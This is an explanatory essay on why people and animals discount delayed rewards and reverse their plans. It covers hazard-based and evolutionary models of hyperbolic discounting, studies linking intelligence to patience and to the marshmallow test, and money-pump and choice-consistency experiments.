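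In 1998 Peter Sozou asked what happens if the animal does not know the hazard rate. It should then average the survival curves for all the possible rates, weighting each by its probability. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, give the case in which low hazards are the most likely and the probability falls off exponentially, with an average hazard of k:

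probability density of λ = (1/k) × e^(−λ/k)

The chance that a reward survives for t days is then

∫ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integrals run over all hazards from zero up. This is exactly the hyperbolic curve.

A simpler case shows why the average flattens out. Suppose a bush is equally likely to be safe or risky, and a risky bush has a one-half chance of losing its berries each day. The berries survive one day with probability 0.75, two days with probability 0.625 and three days with probability 0.5625. The first day of waiting reduces their expected value by 25 percent, the second by 17 percent and the third by 10 percent. Berries that have lasted two days are probably on a safe bush, so a third day adds less risk.

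*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates two assumptions in Sozou's account. The first is that the perceived chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. The second is that a reward's value is its size multiplied by that chance, which leaves no room for a dislike of waiting itself. Story and colleagues report that Takahashi and colleagues found support for the first assumption. People's estimates of the chance of receiving delayed money fell hyperbolically, and those whose estimates fell faster also discounted more. For Sozou's account to work, though, the risks would have to be large. With a discount rate of k = 1 per day, half of all rewards due tomorrow would be lost before they arrived.

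### What the survivor learns

Sozou's argument explains the shape of the curve, but not why anyone would reverse a choice. Suppose again that a person can have 60 units on Saturday or 100 on Sunday, and that they discount only because either reward may vanish, with an average hazard k of 1 per day. On Monday they plan to wait, like the hyperbolic discounter. By Saturday neither reward has vanished in five days, which is evidence that the hazard is low. To update, they multiply the probability of each hazard λ by e^(−5λ), the chance that a reward would survive five days under it. The updated distribution has the same shape as before, but the average hazard is now k/(1 + 5k), or one sixth per day. On Saturday the 100 units are worth 100/(1 + 1/6), or about 86, so the person still prefers to wait.

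| When the person compares | Fixed hyperbolic curve, k = 1 | Learns from the rewards' survival |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 or 14.3: wait | 10 or 14.3: wait |
| Friday | 30 or 33.3: wait | 50 or 71.4: wait |
| Saturday | 60 or 50: take 60 | 60 or 85.7: wait |

In the right-hand column, the later reward is always worth 1.43 times as much as the sooner one. Learning doesn't change the ranking, because the choice matters only if the rewards last until Saturday, and on Monday the person already allows for what the rewards' survival would reveal. This contradicts Dasgupta and Maskin's argument that the person should become more determined to wait as the days go by.

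This holds for more than one formula. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved that someone who updates their beliefs correctly and, apart from the hazard, discounts exponentially will always stick to their plan, whatever pattern the hazard follows. Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, considered people who discount only because a reward may not arrive. If the chance of getting it falls steadily towards zero with delay, anyone who maximizes expected utility keeps the same ranking of rewards as the dates approach.

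Sozou's account produces reversals only if the animal applies the same curve afresh each day, as if it had learned nothing from the reward's survival. Halevy considers whether people might follow such a "hard-wired decision rule" even in experiments that promise certain payment. A fixed rule could be good enough for animals that rarely get a second chance to decide, and it saves them from keeping track of how long each reward has lasted. But an animal that does get a second chance can choose badly by following it. On Saturday, someone using the rule takes 60 units instead of a reward that is really worth about 86.

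Another difficulty is that the risk of death increases each year after about age 14, which should make people discount distant years more steeply than near ones. Halevy shows that learning can outweigh this. People who don't know how frail they are should take each year they survive as a sign of good health. If they start out uncertain enough, the risk they perceive can fall while their true risk rises, but they too would stick to their plans.

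### Berries that may ripen early

Dasgupta and Maskin obtain reversals by making the timing of a reward uncertain. Their blackbird faces a constant hazard r from crows, but the berries may also ripen before the expected day T, with probability q per day. The bird values berries worth V at

V × [q × ∫ e^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) × e^(−rT)]

where the integral runs from 0 to T. The first term covers early ripening and the second covers ripening on the expected day. If t days pass and nothing ripens, the chance of early ripening on each remaining day rises to q/(1 − qt), but fewer such days remain.

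Suppose raspberries worth 100 units are due on day 5 and blackberries worth 140 on day 10, with r = 0.1 and q = 0.05.

| Days passed, nothing ripe yet | Raspberries | Blackberries | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2 | 70.0 | Blackberries |
| 2 | 76.1 | 77.8 | Blackberries |
| 3 | 82.9 | 82.4 | Raspberries |
| 4 | 90.8 | 87.5 | Raspberries |
| Just before 5 | 100 | 93.3 | Raspberries |

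The bird prefers the blackberries at first only because they have an even chance of ripening early. That chance shrinks with each day they stay unripe. The raspberries lose their chance of early ripening too, but this matters less because they are smaller and due soon. After about 2.8 days, the bird prefers the raspberries. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that under these assumptions the two values can cross only once, and always in this direction. The same argument applies to chores, including O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of choosing seven hours of work on April 1 and then putting it off.

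The blackbird gains by switching, so its reversal is not a mistake and it would not want to prevent it. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that mistakes arise when an animal can see how large a reward is and when it usually comes, but not how likely it is to come early. Its urges then fit the average case, and they mislead it in a laboratory where food always arrives exactly on time. A pigeon that repeatedly faces the same unusual choice can learn to block the urge, which is why it starts pecking the third key.

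In the numerical example, exact timing alone doesn't make switching a mistake. If the crows were as common as before but the berries ripened exactly on schedule, then on day 5 the 140 units would be worth 140 × e^(−0.5), or 85, and the bird would be right to take the 100. A chance of early ripening can only make the later reward more attractive, so a bird that prefers the smaller reward despite that chance has even more reason to take it when the chance is removed. Switching is therefore a mistake in the simple model only if rewards in the laboratory are also safer than in the wild. If no reward ever vanishes there, a bird that follows its urge gets 100 units instead of the 140 it would get by waiting. In Dasgupta and Maskin's more general version, rewards can also come late, and exact timing alone could make switching a mistake.

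The pigeon experiments fit this account, but they also fit pigeons with a fixed hyperbolic discount curve and some ability to learn. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that a better test would be to study the choices different species typically face, since some of those choices may give a species no reason to reverse its preferences. They also acknowledge that it is puzzling why an animal that can learn to block an urge has not evolved a way to switch it off. They suggest that such a switch may be too hard to build into the body, or that blocking the urge works well enough.

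### Time that an animal could spend elsewhere

Waiting also uses up time, and many ecologists assume that animals maximize food per unit of time. Story and colleagues show that this produces a hyperbola as well. Suppose an animal picks whichever reward has the highest

A / (m + D)

where m is the short time that even an "immediate" reward takes to collect. This ranks rewards exactly as the hyperbolic formula does with k = 1/m. With m = 1 day, an animal following the rule therefore plans on Monday to wait for the 100 units and takes the 60 on Saturday.

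Waiting from Saturday to Sunday earns 40 more units, so switching is a mistake unless the animal could earn more than that elsewhere in the extra day. Story and colleagues give the example of a lawyer paid by the hour, who might sensibly buy a dull sandwich on a weekday but queue for a good lunch on a Saturday. If the same pair of rewards came round after every meal and there were nothing else to eat, an animal that always waited would average 14.3 units a day and one that always switched would average 10. The rule goes wrong on Saturday because it includes only the time still to go and leaves out what the animal normally earns in a day.

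### Disasters that strike everyone

Biologists and economists have also derived discounting from reproduction. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, start from the result that natural selection favours discounting at the population's growth rate plus its death rate. A parent who delays a birth by a year may die first. If the population is growing, a child born a year later is also a smaller share of it. When each individual's risks are independent of everyone else's, both effects are constant and discounting is exponential.

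However, estimates from present-day hunter-gatherers suggest that 1 percent of ten-year-olds and 4 percent of sixty-year-olds died each year in our evolutionary past, and that the population barely grew on average over two million years. These rates are too low to explain the discount rates found in studies of modern people, which are as high as 12 to 20 percent a year.

Robson and Samuelson narrow the gap with aggregate risk, risk that strikes many individuals at once, such as a drought or an epidemic. Suppose 1 percent of people of every age die in an ordinary year, and a disaster once a century kills 90 percent. The average death rate is about 1.9 percent a year. For the population to stay level in the long run, it must grow by 2.3 percent a year between disasters. A disaster shrinks every family line in the same proportion, whenever its members had their children, so it doesn't favour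 having children sooner or later. Only ordinary years affect the timing, and in those years delay is penalised by 2.3 percent for growth plus 1 percent for deaths. The favoured discount rate is therefore 3.3 percent, although average growth and average deaths add up to only 1.9. Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* uses a starker case, a population that either doubles every year or dies out. Discounting makes no difference to a population that dies out, so selection favours the rate that suits the one that keeps doubling.

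Even this rate is far below 12 percent, and the disasters would have to be much worse or more frequent to explain the higher estimates. The discount rate can change with age if disasters affect some ages more than others. Robson and Samuelson describe conditions under which it falls as people get older. This looks like present bias but causes no preference reversals, just as Strotz's champagne drinker stays consistent about his birthday, because the discounting depends on the person's age rather than on how far away the reward is.

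The theory is also sensitive to its assumptions. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) report that the difference between shared and individual risk disappears in a model where time runs continuously and births and deaths don't depend on age. The difference generally returns when births and deaths do depend on age. They also answer the objection that hunter-gatherers had no use for a discount rate because they could neither save nor borrow. Hunter-gatherers could exercise patience through the large transfers of food and care between generations.

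### Why animals want more than offspring

If selection favours only reproduction, it is not obvious why animals want food, warmth, status and sex rather than just offspring. Robson and Robalino answer that an animal has too few offspring to learn from. Suppose option A gives one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, while option B has the probabilities the other way round. An animal that tries each option once and then commits to whichever did better, choosing at random if they tie, ends up with the worse option a third of the time. An animal born with a taste for A never makes this mistake. Inherited tastes reflect many generations of trial and error, while the animal uses its own knowledge to find food today.

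This explains why an animal has many wants, but not why they should conflict. In Robson and Robalino's model, one utility function combines the foods and determines how much time to spend on each. An animal that feels hungry and thirsty can weigh the two needs and go to whichever place is better overall. Conflict between wants seems to waste effort, so selection ought to remove it.

### When the best design contains a conflict

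Adi Livnat and Nicholas Pippenger (2006) proved in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* that when physical limits restrict what a decision-making system can compute, the best possible system can contain selfish agents in conflict with one another, although the whole system serves a single purpose. Conflict can therefore evolve even if selection acts only on the whole animal and never favours one part at the expense of another.

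An invented example shows how a limit on computation can have this effect. An animal must decide whether to go to a feeding place. Half the time there is food and no predator, and going gains 10 units. In 20 percent of cases there is food and a predator, and going loses 20. In the other 30 percent there is neither, and going loses 5. One part of the animal's brain can smell food and another can smell predators, but neither receives the other's signal. Each part can push the animal forward, push it back or do nothing. Every push reduces the payoff by 1 unit, and the animal goes only if the forward pushes outnumber the backward ones.

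| Design | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Neither part ever pushes | 0 |
| Food part pushes forward when it smells food | 0.3 |
| Predator part pushes forward when it smells no predator | 2.7 |
| Food part pushes forward at food, predator part pushes back at predators | 4.1 |
| One part that could read both signals | 4.5 |

The fourth design is the best that two such parts can achieve, even though it leaves the animal torn between food and safety. One part behaves like an agent that cares only about food, and the other like an agent that cares only about safety. When both smells are present, the parts push against each other and waste 2 units while the animal stands still. The conflict disappears only in the last design, which needs a part that can take in more information.

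Livnat and Pippenger showed that selection can in principle favour inner conflict, but not that the limits on real brains are of the kind that make conflict worthwhile, or that any particular human conflict arose this way. Their result doesn't depend on delay, so it doesn't by itself explain impatience.

### One learner for each need

Dulberg and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, tested a related idea in simulations. Their agents had to maintain homeostasis, keeping several bodily variables at healthy levels as an animal does with water and energy. They learned by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that followed. One kind of agent had a single learner that used one overall measure of success, while the other was a collection of subagents, each learning to satisfy a separate need.

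Suppose a meal reduces an agent's energy shortage by 3 units but increases its water shortage by 2. A single learner whose reward is the total improvement receives +1. A modular agent has separate learners for energy and water, which receive +3 and −2, so each learns how the meal affected its own need.

Dulberg and colleagues tested the agents in a variety of environments. The modular agents coped better when the environment changed, and they kept their variables in balance better as the number of conflicting needs grew. They also explored without being instructed to, whereas designers usually have to add exploration to a learning agent, for example by making it act at random some of the time. Dulberg and colleagues attribute the modular agents' advantages to this exploration and to a more efficient representation of what they had learned. They suggest the same principles may explain why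 people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

The simulations go beyond the earlier proof by showing that separate subagents have an advantage in learning, not only in a finished design. But they compared the subagents with standard single learners, which doesn't show that every unified design would do worse. The researchers also built the division into the agents, so we don't know whether evolution or training would produce it unaided. And the subagents differ in which need they serve, while the planner and the doer differ in how much they care about the future.

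### Impatient and patient parts

*The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* comes closer to the planner and the doer. It models a population of agents that gather a resource to survive and reproduce. Each agent has an automatic process, which follows a rigid consumption rule that is strongly biased towards the present, and a controlled process, which adapts to the environment and looks ahead. The model assumes this difference, based on evidence about people.

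A mixture of this kind can produce reversals even if each part is consistent. Suppose one part doesn't discount at all, another discounts exponentially with a discount factor of δ = 0.1 a day, and the person acts on the average of the two parts' valuations. The patient part always prefers 100 units on Sunday to 60 on Saturday, and the impatient part always prefers the 60. On Monday the impatient part values both rewards at almost nothing, so the average is about 30 for the smaller reward and 50 for the larger, and the person plans to wait. On Saturday the averages are 60 and (100 + 10)/2 = 55, so the person takes the 60.

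This model averages several exponential curves, as Sozou's does. But Sozou's weights are beliefs about a hazard, which should change as the reward survives, while the weights here are the strengths of two motives, and the reward's survival gives no reason to change them. With a spread of impatient and patient parts in the right proportions, the average would be exactly 1/(1 + kt), and the person would reverse their preferences just as a hyperbolic discounter does.

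*The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* cites research in which interfering with people's controlled processing made them more likely to choose immediate rewards, and brain studies linking this bias to evolutionarily older structures. These findings suggest that impulse and foresight rely on partly different processes in people today, but they don't show that selection favoured the conflict between them. If foresight evolved later, on top of an older system for pursuing immediate rewards, the two could conflict simply because evolution modifies existing brains rather than starting again.

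## Are more intelligent people more patient and more consistent over time?

If foresight depends on a controlled process that competes with an automatic one, people who are better at deliberate thought should be better at waiting. Intelligence might make people more patient, so that they discount later rewards less, or more consistent, so that they reverse fewer plans. These traits are separate, since a person can be impatient without ever breaking a plan, or patient when planning ahead but still give in on the day. If people with low test scores are more likely to take the money today, the reason could be either impatience or inconsistency.

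### How much more patient?

Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined 26 estimates from 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and delay discounting. More intelligent people tended to discount delayed rewards less, but this correlation accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in discounting. If both traits follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will be more patient about 57 times in 100.

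Bortolotti, Dohmen and colleagues (2020), in *Patience, Cognitive Abilities, and Cognitive Effort*, point out that most of these studies tested children, adolescents or people with addictions or psychological problems. But according to the review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, later large studies found similar correlations, from 0.17 to 0.31.

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2007), in *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, tested a representative sample of adults in Germany. People had 90 seconds to match symbols to digits and another 90 to name animals. Then 500 of them chose between 100 euros that day and a larger sum in a year, with a one-in-seven chance of receiving what they chose. The typical person wanted a return of almost 30 percent to wait. Someone who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average scorer and the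 top sixth, wanted about 2.5 percentage points less. The link remained when the researchers allowed for education, income and limits on borrowing. It also remained when they left out everyone who had thought about market interest rates, so it wasn't only due to able people treating the experiment as an investment.

*Cognitive Skills Explain Economic Preferences, Strategic Behavior, and Job Attachment among Truckers* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) reports on 1,066 trainee drivers at an American trucking company. The drivers took a pattern-matching IQ test and chose between 80 dollars later and 45 to 75 dollars sooner. The lowest-scoring third wanted an interest rate 20 to 37 percent higher than the top third did to wait for the larger payment.

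In *Individual Differences in Delay Discounting*, Shamosh and colleagues studied 103 healthy adults to find out why more intelligent people tend to discount the future less. They suspected working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. People with better working memory did discount less, but working memory explained nothing that general intelligence didn't already explain. The researchers also scanned participants' brains during memory tasks. Activity in the left anterior prefrontal cortex, a region that helps combine different kinds of information, had a correlation of −0.40 with discounting and accounted for part of the link between discounting and intelligence.

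These correlations don't show that intelligence causes patience. Patient children may study more and so score higher.

### Choices with and without the present

The German participants always compared today with the same date a year later, so their answers can't separate β from δ. Other studies added choices between two future dates.

Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012), in *Who is “Behavioral”?*, tested final-year students at a school in Santiago, Chile, most of whom had been there since they were four or five. The students chose between 500 pesos (about 80 cents) "right now" and sums from 450 to 950 pesos a week later. About a quarter of the 173 students were fully patient, meaning they always took the larger sum. Students with maths scores one standard deviation higher were about 10 percentage points more likely to do so. The second of the two year groups also chose between payments in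 four weeks and in five.

Bortolotti and colleagues made a similar comparison with 107 adults in Tbilisi, Georgia. They combined a numeracy test with the cognitive reflection test, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 together and the bat costs 1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 0.05, but many people say 0.10.

| Who chose, and what the figures show | One payment immediate | Both payments in the future |
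|---|---|---|
| 81 Chilean students: rise in the chance of being fully patient, per standard deviation of maths score | 11 points | 5 points, not significant |
| 107 adults in Tbilisi, hypothetical money: rise in patience, in standard deviations, per point on the ability index | 0.24 | 0.16, not significant |

In both rows, ability matters more when one payment is immediate, as it would if able people had less present bias. But neither sample is large enough to establish the difference, and Benjamin and colleagues could not distinguish their two effects statistically. They also counted how often each student was patient between weeks four and five but impatient between now and next week, and found no significant link with maths scores. However, students who chose money "right now" were paid at lunchtime the next day. In Nairobi, a delay of a few hours removed almost all present bias over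 money, so the Chilean choices may not have involved the present. *Which preferences associate with school performance?*, a study of university students, found a correlation of only −0.05 between scores on the cognitive reflection test and present bias.

The link between ability and patience disappeared in Tbilisi when the money was real. People could win up to 195 lari, in a city where the median household had about 330 lari a month. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that imagining a future payment takes more effort for less able people, and that they make that effort when the stakes are large. However, the real payments came after eight weeks rather than a year, and only one person in five received any money. Shamosh and Gray had found a weaker link in studies where chance decided the payment.

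The truckers' patience rose with IQ by a similar amount whether or not one payment was immediate. Burks and colleagues take this as evidence that intelligence doesn't work by controlling impulses. But when they fitted the beta-delta model, both β and δ rose with IQ. The different lengths of the waits may explain the apparent contradiction. Waits that began that day lasted one or five days, while waits that began later lasted one or four weeks. A constant daily discount removes very little value in a single day, so in the model, most of any reluctance to wait one day lowers β, whatever its real cause.

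The researchers in Chile, Georgia and the United States asked each person about all the dates on a single day, so they tested stationarity. Halevy's experiment showed that someone who passes such a test may still break their plans.

### Loading the mind and giving reasons

Benjamin and colleagues also tried to change how much thought students gave to their choices, by asking 37 students in the year below to remember seven digits while answering some of the questions. The same kind of load had made people choose cake over fruit salad. Remembering the digits had no detectable effect on the students' patience, but it didn't consistently lower their marks on a maths quiz either, so the load may have been too weak, or the sample too small, to show an effect.

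They then asked the students to write down a reason for each choice. Among the 20 who had not been under load the first time, the average number of patient choices rose from 4.25 to 5.05 out of 6. This suggests that some impatience comes from answering without much thought. But the students were seeing the questions for the second time, and a person who has to justify an answer may choose the one that sounds more sensible.

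### Do able people just make fewer mistakes?

Research on risk gives a reason to doubt that intelligence changes preferences. Many studies have found that more able people are more willing to take risks. But Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 62 estimates from 30 studies and found no credible link between ability and risk preference. Less able people made more errors, and whether those errors looked like caution or risk-taking depended on the design of the task.

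The same could happen with delayed payments. A Chilean student who answered at random would choose to wait in about three of the six choices, like someone who needs 700 pesos next week to give up 500 now, a return of 40 percent a week. A trucker who answered at random would look like someone who values 80 dollars tomorrow the same as 60 dollars today, which implies a β of about 0.75 in the beta-delta model. In lists like these, errors look like impatience, and when the wait is one day, they look like present bias.

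Burks and colleagues reply that errors alone would make the choices of less able people more scattered without moving them in one direction. This holds only if people are equally likely to err either way, and someone who would always wait can err only by failing to wait. Truckers with lower scores did make more errors. Within a list, a person should switch from one option to the other at most once, and drivers in the top quarter for IQ were about 15 percent more likely than those in the bottom quarter to switch at most once in every list about delays.

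Random answering can't be the whole explanation in Chile, where only 3 of 81 students chose 450 pesos in a week over 500 now, so the students could evidently compare two numbers. But deciding how much a week's wait is worth is harder, and people who are unsure may give answers pulled towards the middle, as in Enke and Graeber's model. The German results are harder to explain as mistakes, because some participants took the 100 euros in every row of the list. Any mistake by these participants would have made them look more patient, so errors there worked in both directions.

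A direct test would use a list of choices on which mistakes look like patience. Suppose people choose between 100 dollars today and sums from 101 to 106 dollars in a year. Most would probably take the 100 every time, while someone answering at random would wait about half the time. If less able people still chose the immediate money more often, errors could not explain the difference. On the Chilean and American lists, mistakes looked like impatience.

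### The marshmallow test

The best-known evidence that self-control goes with intelligence comes from studies of children. Beginning in the late 1960s, the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues left children at a nursery school on the Stanford campus alone to make the choice described earlier, between a treat now and a larger one if they waited. Years later, those who had waited longer scored higher on the SAT, an American university entrance test.

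Mischel's team linked longer waiting in the marshmallow test to higher SAT scores, but the sample was tiny. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) note in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* that the team reached only 185 of the original 653 children. The team found the link only among children who could see the treat and had received no advice on how to wait, and it had SAT scores for just 35 of them. The correlation with waiting time was 0.57 for maths and 0.42 for the verbal test.

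Watts and colleagues analysed a later study of 918 American children who took a seven-minute version of the test at four and a half. They focused on the 552 whose mothers had no college degree, partly because two thirds of the other children waited the full seven minutes, so their waiting times varied little.

| Correlation of waiting time with school achievement | Age 6 or 7 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|
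| No adjustment | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Allowing for family background, home and early ability | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Also allowing for skills and behaviour at the time of the test | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last row is not significantly different from zero. Waiting time was barely related to behaviour problems even before any adjustment.

Critics can object that such adjustments remove part of what the test measures. If reasoning ability helps children wait, adjusting for it hides one way in which waiting and achievement are connected. Children who waited seven minutes scored about 9 points higher than the others on an early maths test, where a standard deviation is 15 points. So patience is associated with ability at this age, but how long a child waited adds little information once we know the child's ability and home background.

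The test also doesn't separate impatience from inconsistency. A child who eats the treat at once may prefer to have it now, while a child who waits three minutes and then gives up has abandoned a plan. After adjustment for background, children who gave up after two to seven minutes did as well at 15 as those who waited to the end. Only those who gave up within 20 seconds did worse. If anything, this suggests that low achievement is associated with not trying to wait rather than with giving up partway.

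Some children who don't wait may doubt that the second treat will come. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, children waited an average of 734 seconds in the ordinary version of the test, but only 535 or 394 seconds after adults had failed to keep commitments.

*Delay of gratification and adult outcomes* (Sperber, Vandell and colleagues, 2024) followed 702 of the children in the later study to age 26. Waiting time correlated at 0.17 with education and −0.17 with body mass index, but these correlations almost disappeared after adjustment. A team that included Mischel followed the Stanford children into their forties. Waiting time did not predict their net worth, their expensive debts or how much they procrastinated, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers*.

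### What high ability does not remove

High scorers still make impatient choices that are hard to justify. In a pilot study, Benjamin and colleagues tested Harvard undergraduates and found that a third of those with a perfect SAT maths score were not fully patient, even over small sums and short waits. Among the truckers in the top quarter for IQ, β was at most about 0.95 and the daily δ at most about 0.99. Taken literally, that δ means 80 dollars in a year is worth about 2 dollars today, and nobody plans their life that way. Even the most able drivers wanted far more for a short wait than their long-run plans could support, though some of this impatience may also be error.

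Ability may help people foresee their own behaviour without changing what they want at the time. The truckers also played Hit 15, a game against a computer in which players take turns adding one, two or three points to a total and the first to reach 15 wins. Winning requires reasoning backwards from the end, as a sophisticated person does when facing a deadline. The company forgave the cost of a driver's training after a year, but more than half left sooner and owed it in full. The best players at Hit 15 were about twice as likely to stay as the worst. They may have predicted their own behaviour better before signing up, or they may have been better at a job that involves planning routes and hours.

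The Berkeley students in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues had passed a competitive admissions process, yet on average they chose to do less work when the day came than they had planned. The experiment had no comparison group of lower scorers, so it doesn't show whether people with higher ability cut their planned work by less.

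## Does reflection make people consistent utility maximizers?

Able people break their plans too, but thinking carefully about their choices might still make people more consistent. Someone whose choices conflict can end up paying for nothing, which gives them a reason to change once they notice. If they kept noticing and correcting conflicts, they would eventually become a utility maximizer, an agent whose choices all fit one fixed ranking of outcomes. The standard argument for this uses a money pump, a series of trades that a person accepts one at a time but that together leave them with what they started with, minus the fees.

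### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Suppose the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day holds a ticket that pays 60 units on Saturday, and a trader holds one that pays 100 units on Sunday. On Monday the trader offers to swap tickets for a fee of 1 unit, and on Saturday the trader offers to swap them back for a fee of 5.

| Day | Offer | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
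| Monday | Swap the 60 for the 100, fee 1 | 10 | 14.3 − 1 = 13.3 |
| Saturday | Swap the 100 for the 60, fee 5 | 50 | 60 − 5 = 55 |

The person accepts both offers, gets the first ticket back and has lost 6 units. An exponential discounter would never pay for both trades. But Strotz's theorem implies that anyone who discounts rewards by their delay, but not exponentially, will reverse their ranking of some pair of rewards, and a trader could use that pair to exploit them.

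Money pumps work faster on people with circular preferences, who prefer an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, than on hyperbolic discounters. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) observe in *Who Is (More) Rational?* that a trader could extract unlimited money from a person with circular preferences. A hyperbolic discounter has one coherent ranking at any given moment, so the trader has to wait for it to change. The ranking of these two tickets also reverses only once, so the trader needs a new pair to take another 6 units.

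The argument works only if someone offers both trades, the person is naive and so expects on Monday to keep the 100, and each day they do whatever they prefer that day. If any of these conditions fails, the person can keep their 6 units without changing how they discount.

The first premise is not far-fetched. In the earlier payday loan example, the naive borrower paid 75 dollars in fees and still owed 115.

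The second premise is false for a sophisticated person, who foresees on Monday that they would swap back. Accepting the first offer would therefore mean paying 1 unit now and ending up with 55 on Saturday, which is worth 55/6 − 1 = 8.2 on Monday. What they already have is worth 10, so they refuse. But they still end up with 60 units instead of 100, and their foresight exposes them to a different loss.

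Suppose they hold the ticket for 100 from the start and know that the trader will visit on Saturday. If the trader stays away, the ticket is worth 14.3 on Monday. If the trader comes, they will end up with 55 on Saturday, which is worth 9.2 on Monday. They would therefore pay up to 5.1 units on Monday to keep the trader away. If they pay 3, they end the week with the same ticket and 3 fewer units.

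Someone who could turn the trader down on Saturday would lose nothing. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute person adopts a plan and later carries it out because they adopted it, even if they would choose differently without the plan. In the original example, they pay 1 unit on Monday, refuse on Saturday and collect 100 on Sunday. The third premise is false for them, because they do on Saturday what they planned on Monday.

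Critics can ask why Monday's plan should count for more on Saturday than what the person wants by then. The 5-unit fee doesn't answer this, since on Saturday the person values 55 units now more than 100 tomorrow. On Ainslie's account, the reason to wait is that giving in now would make it harder to wait on later occasions. But a person who waits for that reason prefers waiting once they count the later rewards, so they are still following their current preference. McClennen's resolute person is supposed to keep the plan even if there are no later occasions.

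The threat of losing money is thus a reason to foresee one's reversals or keep one's plans, but it need not change how a person values delayed rewards. Someone who saw only the trades could not tell a resolute hyperbolic discounter from a patient exponential one, since both would swap on Monday and refuse on Saturday.

### How close people come to maximizing something

Economists can test for utility maximization without knowing what a person wants, by checking whether any single ranking of the options could have produced all their choices. Choi and colleagues did this with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 problems, participants divided points between two accounts, at an exchange rate that varied from problem to problem. They knew that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to be chosen.

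Suppose a person divides a budget between X and Y. In one problem, they can have up to 100 points in X, up to 50 in Y, or a proportional mixture, and they choose 20 in X and 40 in Y. In another, the limits are reversed, and they choose 40 in X and 20 in Y. Each time, they could have chosen the other mixture and had a fifth of their budget left, so the two choices imply opposite preferences and no ranking fits both. The conflict disappears only if both budgets shrink by 20 percent, so this person's consistency score is 0.8, where 1 is perfectly consistent.

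The average score was 0.881. People with higher incomes and more education scored higher, and older people scored lower. Choi and colleagues found that when the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15 to 19 percent more wealth, after allowing for income, education, age and family structure. The link hardly weakened when they also allowed for the household's income in earlier years. They think the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions. But this is a correlation, and the abilities that go with patience may help people both to score well and to build up wealth.

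People may also be more consistent in some settings than in others. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) uses supermarket records for 1,055 people who also took part in an experiment on risk. It explains that a person's consistency scores might differ between the shop and the experiment because their preferences, budgets and habits of choosing may differ too.

A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices either. Someone who put every point into X, even when Y offered more points and the same chance of paying out, would score a perfect 1. When Choi and colleagues also counted this kind of mistake, the average score fell to 0.733.

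More importantly here, the score doesn't measure consistency over time. A hyperbolic discounter who made all 25 choices in one sitting could still score 1. Choi and colleagues note that choices can fail the test when something that affects a person's preferences changes between choices. The passage of time could do this, but they didn't design their experiment to detect that effect.

### Letting people correct themselves

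In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people want to be consistent, which low scores don't show. They studied six choice axioms, the consistency rules that utility theory requires, with 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University. For each axiom, participants decided whether to let a rule choose between lotteries for them or to choose for themselves. Under the rule of transitivity, for example, a person who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give this person C over A. On average, about 85 percent of participants accepted each rule and 11 percent accepted each opposite.

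Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules in such choices. Participants broke rules they had accepted 30 percent of the time and rules they had not accepted 24 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had chosen. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

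In 47 percent of the 468 conflicts, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule, and in 13 percent they dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that the lottery choices participants changed had been mistakes by their own standards. In another 37 percent, participants left the conflict alone. Tiredness may explain some of these cases, because participants left conflicts alone more often late in the session, though this trend was clear only in a version of the experiment with more conflicts to resolve.

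When participants' lottery choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 20 percent of cases. So some of the 47 percent probably reflects a readiness to follow any rule on the screen rather than conviction.

### Where the result holds

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data so that people with many conflicts didn't count for more than people with few. They confirmed that people accept the real rules far more often than the opposites. But people revised their lotteries significantly more often for the real rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases: transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the person in the earlier broccoli and yogurt example violated.

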